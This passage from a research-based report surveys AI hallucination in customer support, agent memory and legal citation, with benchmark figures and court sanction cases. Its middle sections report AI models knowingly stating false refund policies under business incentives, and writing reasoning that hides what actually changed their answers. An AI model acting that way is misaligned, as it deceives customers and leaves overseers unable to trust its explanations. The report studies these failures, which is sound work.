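This helps explain why better search results made almost no difference. When Stoianov and colleagues replaced the GRPO agent's search results with the correct passages in 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base, its flagged rate went from 8.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-5.5 the entire knowledge base lowered its rate only from 17.5% to 17.1%. Most remaining errors came from how the models used the correct text. However, searching only 12 files is easier than finding a precedent among millions of court opinions.

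The rates depend heavily on the judge, but all four judges the researchers tried ranked the two models in the same order. Kimi K3, a model from another developer, flagged 4.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 1.5% of the GRPO agent's. Human assessors also ranked them in that order. They reviewed 800 live conversations per model without knowing which model had written the answers, and found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 0.6% of the GRPO agent's.

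In a separate live trial with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the GRPO agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the older bot. A closed conversation may still leave the problem unsolved, but the share of repeat contacts within 48 hours was also lower, at 28.9% compared with 34.1%.

### LinkedIn's near-zero rate

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, report a much lower hallucination rate for their employer's support agent. They compared it with three simpler RAG systems on 100 past support interactions, running each interaction several times. The simpler systems hallucinated in 4.8% to 6.2% of responses, and the full agent in less than 0.1%. They attribute the difference to instructions to build answers from retrieved articles and rely less on what the model learned in training.

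LinkedIn counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim that cannot be traced to the retrieved support articles. This includes true statements from the model's memory but excludes faithful summaries of outdated articles. T-Tech's main measure also counts broken response rules, such as omitting something the agent must tell the customer, so its 8.6% is not comparable with LinkedIn's 0.1%. The 0.6% from T-Tech's human assessors is based on a definition closer to LinkedIn's.

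The LinkedIn figure is also more precise than the test justifies. If a system makes no errors on 100 independent questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and repeated runs on the same questions add only limited information. The judge was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In a separate check on 100 support chats, the automatic evaluation matched human labels 87% of the time, which is too low to confirm an error rate below one in a thousand.

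LinkedIn has a sensible defence against outdated policies. Each update of the document store creates a dated snapshot, and the agent searches only the latest one, so a retired article stays in the archive but no longer appears in results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when the store has no authoritative document on a question, their agent can avoid inventing an answer but cannot give a correct one. Cursor's logout bug was probably such a case. In their two-week live trial, the share of product questions resolved without a person rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, but they did not report a hallucination rate.

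Both companies tested their own systems on private data, and outsiders cannot easily repeat either study. T-Tech's evidence is stronger because it includes a second sample of 500 conversations, several judges and human reviewers who did not know which system they were grading.

### When the model knows the real policy

A model can also state a false policy just after stating the real one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test designed to distinguish this behaviour from ignorance. It contains 112 cases from eight areas of customer service, such as airline refunds and rental deposits. In 64 of them, the company's interests conflict with something the customer is owed.

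Before each conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. If it answers incorrectly, the conversation doesn't count towards the results. The model then acts as a support agent for a simulated customer, with a private note from the company. In the note for a refund case, the company says cash refunds damage the agent's performance record and tells the agent to avoid them "by any means available", but doesn't mention lying. In the control version, the company asks the agent to resolve the request accurately and according to policy.

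In the control version, none of the 16 models with published figures made false claims in more than 2.1% of the scored conversations. With the business incentive, the 18 models in the main test made false claims in an average of about 24% of scored conversations. GPT-5.5 made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. In one example, a customer wanted a card refund for a charging station that had arrived without its power adapter. Llama 3.1 8B invented a rule that allowed it to give store credit instead because the customer was closing the account.

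That rule did not exist, so from the text alone it looks like Cursor's invented login policy. But Llama had the real policy and an incentive to deny the refund, which fits the earlier definition of lying. Fine-tuning Llama on conversations in which customers received what they were owed reduced its rate of false claims from 51% to 40%.

KnownLieBench checks only that the model knows what the customer is owed. If an agent offers the refund but invents a fee, the preliminary question does not show that it knew there was no fee. When the researchers counted only false claims from conversations where the agent never disclosed what the customer was owed, the rate under the incentive fell from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models they could reanalyse. The label "false policy" covers both inventing a rule and misstating a real one, so the results do not show how often each occurs.

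A developer who finds a false policy in a support transcript can use this method by giving the model the same company policy and customer record, removing the business instructions, and asking the neutral question several times. If the model now answers correctly, the instructions are a more likely cause than missing knowledge, and adding documents to the store is unlikely to fix the problem.

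## Invented reasons and false memories of past decisions

A company can check an invented policy against its real rules, but there may be no written record of the reason for a past decision. A model can still give a plausible reason, whether the decision was a person's, the model's own, or part of an episode that an agent's memory stores only as a summary.

### Reasons for other people's decisions

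A court's holding is close to a reason for its decision. Dahl and colleagues gave four language models a case's citation and year and asked for its main holding. They labelled each answer by whether it agreed with a second answer from the same model, without checking either against the court's opinion. Liu and colleagues later tried to confirm 300 of these holdings and could confirm only 42.

Liu and colleagues kept one answer per case, choosing consistent ones where they could, which gave them 115 consistent answers and 185 inconsistent ones. They checked all 300 in Westlaw and confirmed 42 holdings, or 14%. At least 73 of the 115 consistent answers therefore failed the check, so a model can evidently give the same false holding twice. The 14% is not a general measure of accuracy, because the selection favoured answers that looked correct, but the models were old and had very little information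 to work from.

A language model can write a plausible holding more easily than a plausible case name, because a holding can be worded in many ways and general knowledge of what courts usually decide is enough to make it sound right. To name the case on a given page of a given reporter, the model has to remember the one name that belongs there.

A misstated holding is also harder to refute than an invented case name. Looking up a name takes a minute and usually settles whether the case exists, while checking a holding means reading the opinion and judging whether a paraphrase goes too far. An altered excerpt in Liu and colleagues' test set shows how small the change can be. The original brief cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* for the point that people can sue members of the US Parole Commission under a federal civil rights statute when the members act under the D.C. Revitalization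 Act. The altered version replaces that act with the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. It also gives a wrong page number, but the case name and the result are unchanged. A lawyer who remembered the result could easily accept the false legal basis.

Outside law, the record often gives no reason at all, so a reader may be unable to show that an invented one is wrong.

### Models' explanations of their own answers

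A model's account of its own answer raises a different problem, because it describes a process inside the model. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) repeats the standard distinction between faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, and plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable to people. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

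In 2023, Turpin and colleagues changed prompts to push GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward particular answers. In one version, the correct option in every example question was (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. These changes lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers, and those arguments almost never mentioned the changes to the prompt.

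Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the results show that written reasoning can be an incomplete log of why a system acted.

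An explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is right and nobody has planted a hint. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It hadn't used that method, though its training data contains many explanations of it.

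*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that doesn't require access to the model's internals. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and judges this generous. A researcher then inserts the word "secretly", and the model decides instead that Jordan wanted the credit. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted detail if it changed the decision, as it did here, and leave it out if it didn't.

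Newer results are more favourable to self-explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured how often a model could edit an input so that its own prediction changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But this second study found that, above a modest level of ability, larger models were not consistently more faithful.

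These findings are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well enough to help predict its decisions and still omit what made the difference in one of them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the tests have a weakness, since the same model can give different answers and explanations to an identical prompt. If the answer changes after a researcher inserts a word, chance may be the cause, so a sound test needs several runs of each version of the prompt.

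A model's explanation is even less reliable when someone asks for it later, in a new conversation. The model has the text of its earlier answer but not the internal states that produced it, so it has to infer a reason as it would for someone else's decision. This is similar to adding citations after writing an answer. A developer who may have to account for a decision should save the full prompt, the retrieved documents and the model version at the time. She can then remove a suspected influence and rerun the decision, which gives better evidence than asking the model for its reason.

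### Three places where an agent's memory can go wrong

An agent that works for weeks cannot keep every conversation in its prompt, so it usually has a memory system that turns conversations into short notes and retrieves some of them when they seem relevant. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested each stage of such systems instead of grading only the final answer. The stages are extraction, which stores new facts from a conversation; updating, which replaces a stored fact when it changes; and question answering, which uses the retrieved notes to respond.

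The researchers generated conversations for 20 simulated users, with 3,467 questions and about 15,000 facts that a system should store. After each conversation, they compared the system's notes with the correct ones. The table shows results for the shorter of their two datasets. A version of Mem0 that links memories in a graph scored almost the same as the standard version.

| System | Facts stored | Accuracy of stored notes | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Not answered |
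|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |

Many errors began at extraction. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly recalled that the user's friends Linda and Mark had supported her. She replied that it was Linda and Joseph, but the system still stored Mark. Chen and colleagues also planted false details in the assistant's messages, which the user never confirmed. Systems stored between 19% and 55% of these details, so a model can later treat its own mistake as a fact about the user.

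Wrong updates amounted to at most about 1% of the updates that were due, mostly because the systems made so few updates. Of the updates they did make, the share that were wrong ranged from below 1% for MemOS to nearly 10% for Memobase. Missed updates were far more common than wrong ones, and in a record of decisions, a missed update leaves a reversed decision looking current.

The question-answering figures include the effects of both earlier stages, and GPT-4o wrote the answers and also graded them. MemOS, which did best on most measures, is a product of MemTensor, where several of the researchers work. When the researchers added long stretches of irrelevant conversation, MemOS stored more of the right facts (81.9%), but the accuracy of its notes fell to 43.8%. The share of facts that Mem0 stored fell to 3.2%.

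### How a stored note acquires a reason

A note can be false although every fact in it is true. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, use the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The conversation has to establish that the user moved, that she got the job, and that the job caused the move. If $O(m)$ is the set of claims that a memory $m$ makes and $E$ is the available evidence, then

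$$m \text{ is supported} \iff \text{every } o \in O(m) \text{ is supported by } E.$$

Liu and Zhao examined 400 notes that memory systems had written, half of them from HaluMem conversations. In one conversation, the user hoped to set up a sports academy and separately mentioned her supportive friends. The memory system wrote that she was already building the academy and that her friends were supporting the project.

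The passages that the systems attached as sources did not sufficiently support 42.5% of the notes in one dataset and 51.0% in the other. A search of earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of these, leaving 17% to 21% of all notes unsupported. The labels came from two model assessments, with a further review where the two disagreed. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. The search could have missed some evidence, so the true share of unsupported notes may be a little lower.

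A system can have a model check each note before storing it, but in tests with three models and several ways of checking, 59% to 89% of the unsupported notes still passed. True facts seem to make an invented link more convincing. In controlled examples, the models accepted 65% to 88% of invalid notes when the history contained the facts that the note had combined, but only 0% to 10% when the researchers replaced those facts with irrelevant passages.

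Repeated summarizing may increase errors about whether an event was planned, uncertain or completed. In notes that Gemma wrote and rewrote, these errors rose from 15.8% at first to 78.1% by the fourth round. The notes and settings also differed between rounds, so Liu and Zhao do not claim that rewriting alone caused the increase.

A summary can also remove doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, conversations that mentioned early on that a colleague named Alice had been promoted to administrator. She later lost that role, but in a conversation the products were never given. Both products recorded her promotion as a fact, without marking it as old. An agent using these notes wrongly granted 11 of 16 access requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. When the correction appeared in the same conversation, both products updated their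 notes and the agent did not wrongly grant any requests.

Kwon also varied the wording of the claim. Five models granted 81% of requests when the prompt stated that Alice's clearance was "admin". When it described her as "probably" an administrator, two of the models granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%. These are small, constructed tests by one independent researcher, but they suggest why losing the word "probably" matters. In a related test, a store that kept each remark word for word preserved the doubt.

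In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "false memory" for a different failure, in which correct experience no longer fits, as when a driving system trained in the United States operates in Britain. An agent makes the equivalent mistake with precedents when it applies a genuine decision after conditions have changed. Checking that the decision exists and that its summary is accurate would not reveal this mistake.

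### When several agents share the memory

A false note spreads further when several agents read the same memory store. If five agents make the same claim, they may have found it independently or, as *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) warns, they may all be repeating one outdated note.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of six agents that wrote to a shared store over six rounds. Another agent, the consumer, then answered questions using only the store. The scenarios were fictional, so the consumer could not use knowledge from its training to correct a false note. When the store held a false claim and nothing contradicted it, the consumer repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of tests, whether the consumer was Claude Opus 5 or one of three small open models.

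Li and colleagues compared several rules for deciding which claims may enter the store. Requiring two apparently independent sources kept out true claims more often than false ones. The most successful rule admitted a claim only if it had a recent source labelled authoritative and nothing contradicted it. False answers fell to between 6% and 9%, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let the system answer questions. But this rule also kept out more than half of the true claims, and it depends on the label being correct. None of the practical rules reliably stopped false claims when an agent reworded a copy of one or labelled the copy authoritative.

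Agents can also talk one another out of correct answers before anything reaches a store. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for a plausible wrong answer. In the more elaborate version, one agent stated the wrong answer, another invented supporting details, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubt before giving in. The researchers measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong:

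$$\sigma = \frac{|\text{right alone and wrong after the discussion}|}{|\text{right alone}|}.$$

| Model | After agents without roles | After agents with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 68.7% |

These figures measure persuasion within one conversation, by agents the researchers had scripted to be wrong. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the false answers survived in a stored summary, but some of those results are inconsistent. GPT-5 answered 17.6% of questions wrong on its own and reportedly changed only 1.7% of its correct answers after the role-based discussion, so its error rate could not exceed about 19%, but the paper reports 39.3%.

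GPT-4o's shift after the simpler discussion fell from 46.0% to 17.8% when the researchers told it to settle on its own answer before considering the group's. Training requires more care than prompting. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist false claims, it abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers even when the other agents were right. Adding examples of useful advice to the training reduced this to 1.1%.

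### A reason that enters a decision log

Suppose a company's purchasing committee meets on 12 May. Its secretary writes this entry in the decision log:

> Northfield's contract will not be renewed. Its new quote is 14% above the current price. Legal will review all suppliers' data security in June.

In July, an agent condenses the log and stores this note:

> In May the committee dropped Northfield because of data security concerns.

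Everything in the note has some basis in the entry except the word "because" and the concerns. In September, a manager asks whether the company has ever dropped a supplier over data security. The agent says it has, cites the Northfield decision as precedent, and recommends ending another supplier's contract on the same grounds. The manager can confirm that the decision exists, and the note supports the agent's answer, so the answer will pass a check that stops at the note.

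The note fails under Liu and Zhao's formula. The entry shows that the committee ended the contract, but not that anyone worried about Northfield's security or that this worry decided the matter. Price is a better guess, but the entry doesn't list it as the reason either. An accurate note would be: "The committee did not renew Northfield's contract. The entry records a higher quote but no reason."

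Three stored fields would help the manager find the addition.

| Field | What the memory should keep | What it reveals here |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The number of the log entry, its author, and the fact that an agent wrote the summary | The reason first appears in the agent's summary, not in the secretary's entry |
| Date | 12 May for the decision, July for the summary | The security review had not yet taken place when the committee decided |
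| Verbatim text | The secretary's three sentences | Nothing in them links data security to the decision |

Only the verbatim text directly shows that the link was invented. The manager can use the source field to find the original log, if the log still exists. The dates suggest that the link was invented but don't prove it, because the committee could have had concerns before the review.

The manager should also search other records from before 12 May. An email from the previous week might show that security was the reason, just as earlier conversation supported many of the notes whose attached sources were insufficient. The manager should be more cautious with records from after the decision. If someone logs the September decision as "following the Northfield precedent", a later search will find two entries that appear to agree, although both depend on the July summary.

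These fields are useful only if they survive every later stage of processing. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent whose note-merging step rebuilt the notes' metadata from a fixed list of fields. The step silently dropped everything else about where a note came from, including how many observations supported it. The agent's developers now run an automatic test that compares the total support before and after each merge. A similar test for a decision log could reject any merged note that has lost its entry number, date or original wording.

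## How often models fabricate precedents, and how often these reach the courts

Researchers can count false legal citations by looking each one up, but the rates they report range from 0.1% to 77%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they asked the models, what they counted as an error and which database they checked. Invented reasons in agents' decision logs are harder to count, because the log may be the only record.

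### What a rate depends on

In their 2024 tests, Dahl and colleagues chose the cases they asked about, and general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of the queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). A model drafting a brief, by contrast, can choose its own cases and stay with famous ones. The 58% is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were old and the task was unusually hard.

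The unit of counting matters too. If a share $r$ of a model's citations is false and the errors are independent, the chance that a document with $n$ citations contains at least one false citation is

$$1 - (1-r)^n.$$

With $r = 5\%$ and $n = 10$, this is about 40%. A rate per citation is therefore not directly comparable with the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for legal search tools, which is a rate per answer. Errors probably cluster in the same documents, so the true share of affected documents would be lower than the formula gives.

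The rate is also lower if a researcher makes only the existence check and not the support check.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, covering late 2023 to late 2025. Each model had been the default for free users, so people without a lawyer were likely to use it. The prompts asked for documents similar to real filings in which courts had found AI-generated citations.

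The models produced over 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document. The researchers checked them all in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They counted only two of their five kinds of error, non-existent citations and case name mismatches, so their figures are lower limits.

The last column below applies the formula above to a document with ten citations.

| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in a ten-citation document |
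|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 | about 25% | about 94% |
| Best GPT-4o release, mid-2024 | 1.23% | about 12% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | about 49% |

GPT-5.1 hallucinated much less often than GPT-3.5 but about five times as often as the best GPT-4o release, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.001$). Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucination rates are "no longer consistently decreasing". The data support this but don't show that rates will keep rising. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline in performance, because the researchers picked the best earlier release after seeing the results. The prompts imitate filings that went wrong, so they may also produce more errors than ordinary legal drafting.

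Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. GPT-4o made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5, even though the theory of singletons, facts that appear once in the training data, suggests that obscure cases should cause more. Its other improvements must have outweighed the greater difficulty.

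A lower error rate may not save any work for a reader who has to check the document. The reader must look up every citation, whether or not it is false, and lesser-known cases take longer to verify. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, comparing this to the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases total consumption.

### Models released in 2026

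GPT-5.1 was about a year old by October 2026. Demir tested newer models, but on a narrower task taken from CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the model chooses which of five holdings the court attributed to that case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, "none of these".

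The six language models that generate text often chose a holding anyway. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 38% of these items, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash in about 62%, and GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model included for comparison, in 86%. For a passage citing *In re Bernal*, all six picked the same wrong holding.

Demir made almost a third of the questions unanswerable and ran models that had a reasoning setting at the lowest level above none, so these figures don't show how often models give false citations when drafting. Still, the prompt offered an explicit way to abstain, which an ordinary request for a brief does not. The result suggests that some current models still tend to give a similar holding rather than none.

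Jev, a more cautious model from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong holding in 30% of the unanswerable items, but it also abstained on 26% of the items that had a correct answer, compared with under 8% for every text-generating model.

### Precedents and statutes in other countries

Models seem to get precedents wrong more often than statutes. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave three models 21 essay questions from the exam, each with three kinds of prompt. A law graduate checked every statute and precedent mentioned in the 189 answers. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were false, compared with 14.8% of 2,575 mentions of statutes.

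The definition may explain part of the gap. If a model gives only an article number, a wrong guess will often match another real article, and the checker could count it as correct. An invented precedent is less likely to match a real one by accident. Only one person did the checking, so we don't know how often a second checker would have disagreed.

The pooled figures also don't show the large differences between models. The table combines statutes and precedents, and its totals and averages cover all three kinds of prompt.

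| Model | Mentions of laws and precedents | False | Average exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 1,807 | 29.8% | 29.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 801 | 11.5% | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 408 | 11.0% | 16.9 |

OpenAI's o3 wrote 60% of the mentions and 80% of the false ones, so the 66.9% may mainly reflect that model. Legal experts graded o3 and Claude 3 Opus equally on average, although o3's citations were false more than twice as often. A well-argued answer is therefore weak evidence that its citations are real. Adding the text of relevant statutes to the prompt helped all three models. The share of Claude's mentions that were false fell from 17.6% with example answers alone to 5.1% with statutes as well.

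Models' citations of statutes can be just as unreliable when the model has little information about a country's law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested three freely available models on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and on its Saudi equivalent. Each model was asked, in both Arabic and English, which article governs a given subject. The models could also answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

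The models named the right GDPR article in 94% to 100% of their answers. For the Saudi law, they named a wrong article in 60% to 77%. The language of the question made little difference, so asking in English would not prevent these errors. The models probably saw far more text about the GDPR in training. They had still learned something about the Saudi law, since they got 7% to 40% of these questions right, while a random guess among its 43 articles would be right about 2% of the time.

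Other questions had no correct article. One asked which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but that deadline appears only in the regulations that implement the law. The models named an article in six of nine answers to questions of this type. They reported confidence above 80% for 91% of all their fabricated citations.

Alrajeh collected 372 of the 720 planned answers because of usage limits on the free services, and only 55 of those came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparisons between the three models are therefore imprecise, but the gap between the two laws is large for each model.

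### When the database makes real citations look false

A researcher who checks thousands of citations automatically needs a database to check them against, and any real record missing from it looks like a hallucination. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how much this can distort a rate. He asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and looked up the statute articles they cited in a database of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. If $C$ is the set of citations in an answer and $G$ the set of articles in the database, the score for that answer is

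$$\text{CG} = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|C|}.$$

Between 15% and 21% of the citations in the models' answers appeared to be hallucinated when checked against a May 2026 version of the database, built from about 33,000 court decisions. The figure was 0.1% to 1.1% when the same answers were checked against a version rebuilt about ten weeks later from 58 million decisions.

Ovcharov then checked the suspicious citations against a separate register of legislation. All 54 that the smaller database had flagged were real articles. The larger database flagged only four. Two had article numbers beyond the end of the code they cited, one was a real article that no court in the database had cited, and he could not classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed article.

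The models also ranked differently in the two versions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with the smaller database and Amazon's Nova Pro with the larger one. But 100 questions were too few to establish a difference between any two models in either version.

The size of this distortion is easy to estimate. Let $f$ be the true share of invented citations and $c$ the share of real citations that the database contains. If no invented citation matches an entry by accident, then

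$$\text{reported rate} = f + (1-f)(1-c).$$

Suppose a model invents 1% of its citations and the database contains 85% of the real ones. The reported rate is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.15$, or about 16%, and only about one in 16 flagged citations is invented.

Checking citations against a complete database can still miss errors, because a real article may not cover the subject it is cited for. The near-zero rate in Ukraine shows only that the cited articles exist. Most of the Saudi errors would pass the same check, because the models usually gave the number of a real article about something else. Models of similar quality could therefore produce a near-zero rate in one study and a 77% rate in the other. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each case's name with its reference, and they reduced the risk of missing real cases by using Westlaw, which has wide coverage.

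### What Charlotin's database counts

How many false citations reach the courts also depends on lawyers, who may find and remove them before filing. The most common source on this is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It generally lists only decisions in which a court "explicitly found (or implied)" that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions where a court discussed alleged AI use without confirming it.

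eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded the database's early growth. The later count for 10 October comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and so has an interest in the subject.

| Date | Entries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
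| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |

The database grew by about three entries a day in the second half of 2025, then at a roughly steady rate of about five a day until October 2026. These rates are based on when entries were added to the database, so they also depend on how quickly Charlotin and his contributors find decisions. Of the 2,203 matters, 1,264 date from 2026.

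Better detection could explain some of the increase. eDiscovery Today doubts this, arguing that better detection should also have uncovered many cases from 2023 and 2024. But courts rarely go back to old filings to check their citations. If nobody noticed a false case at the time, no decision discusses it, and Charlotin has nothing to add to his database. The increase is consistent with both more false citations and more suspicious judges.

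Charlotin's list includes a case only if someone notices the error, a court writes about it and someone reports the decision, so "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Totals also differ between collections. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put warnings about hallucinated citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

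Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) suggests that the known cases are a tiny share of all US litigation. That is probably right, but nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted filings from the database, because it doesn't record how many such filings there were or how many contained undetected errors.

The same gap limits comparisons between groups. By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries and lawyers for 587, but these counts do not show which group makes more errors per filing. The database also cannot be used to rank AI tools, because most US entries involving lawyers do not identify the tool, and ChatGPT may lead among those that do because more people use it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the data suggest specialized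 legal tools are more reliable, but that conclusion is uncertain without usage figures.

The entries include misused authorities as well as invented cases. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. The true share may be higher, because this error is harder to notice than an invented case.

### How courts have punished false citations

In June 2025, lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable Avenue, a company accused of infringing a toymaker's trademarks. A lawyer for another defendant found at least 13 nonexistent cases in it and warned Feldman before telling the court. According to Judge Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Feldman then filed two more documents with false citations while she was considering whether to punish him for the brief.

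In his written explanation, Feldman attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca* that came from a law firm's article about *Mata*. His next brief cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast* with a reference that leads to a criminal appeal, *United States v. Camara*. At the hearing, Judge Failla said that a quarter of the cases in the first brief were fake, and Feldman corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60. He had run that brief through three rounds of AI review, including a commercial citation checker, but had not fully checked the citations himself.

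In February 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the client lost because of its lawyer's conduct. She had considered lighter penalties but concluded that Feldman would probably do it again. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) noted that the client could presumably sue Feldman for malpractice.

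In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides submitted false citations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026. The two out-of-state lawyers admitted using AI without verifying its output. She fined them $3,500 and $2,500 and barred them from her court's district for two years. The two local lawyers, who had signed the briefs without reviewing them, had to pay $1,000 each.

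A few days earlier, a federal appeals court had suspended two immigration lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche*, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Courts have disciplined government lawyers too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that Rudy Renfer, a former federal government lawyer, had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations. It limited the penalty to a public reprimand because his career had already suffered.

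Most known cases have milder outcomes. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. It found a dollar amount above $1 in 158 entries, with a median of $3,000, although some of these amounts are the other side's legal fees rather than fines. Many of the decisions Charlotin lists from November 2025 ended with a warning.

### Judges' own errors and new court rules

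A false citation in a court order can do more damage than one in a brief, because later lawyers may rely on the order. In a November 2025 case in Charlotin's database, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations from case law. The entry lists the use of AI as implied, not confirmed.

A court order that exposes a fake case can also spread it. When Judge Castel punished the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached to his order a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion, marked with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis loaded the opinion's full text into their databases, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

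Both companies now put a warning on decisions that discuss false citations and try to remove the links. This doesn't always work, and the software has sometimes linked a fake case to the real case with the same reference. The precautions may have helped with *Varghese*, which only one other court had cited by June 2026, in a decision on another lawyer's AI misuse.

Several US states are writing the duty to check citations into their rules. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, and its State Bar has proposed an explicit duty for lawyers to verify citations. Under a Texas proposal, anyone signing a filing would declare that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

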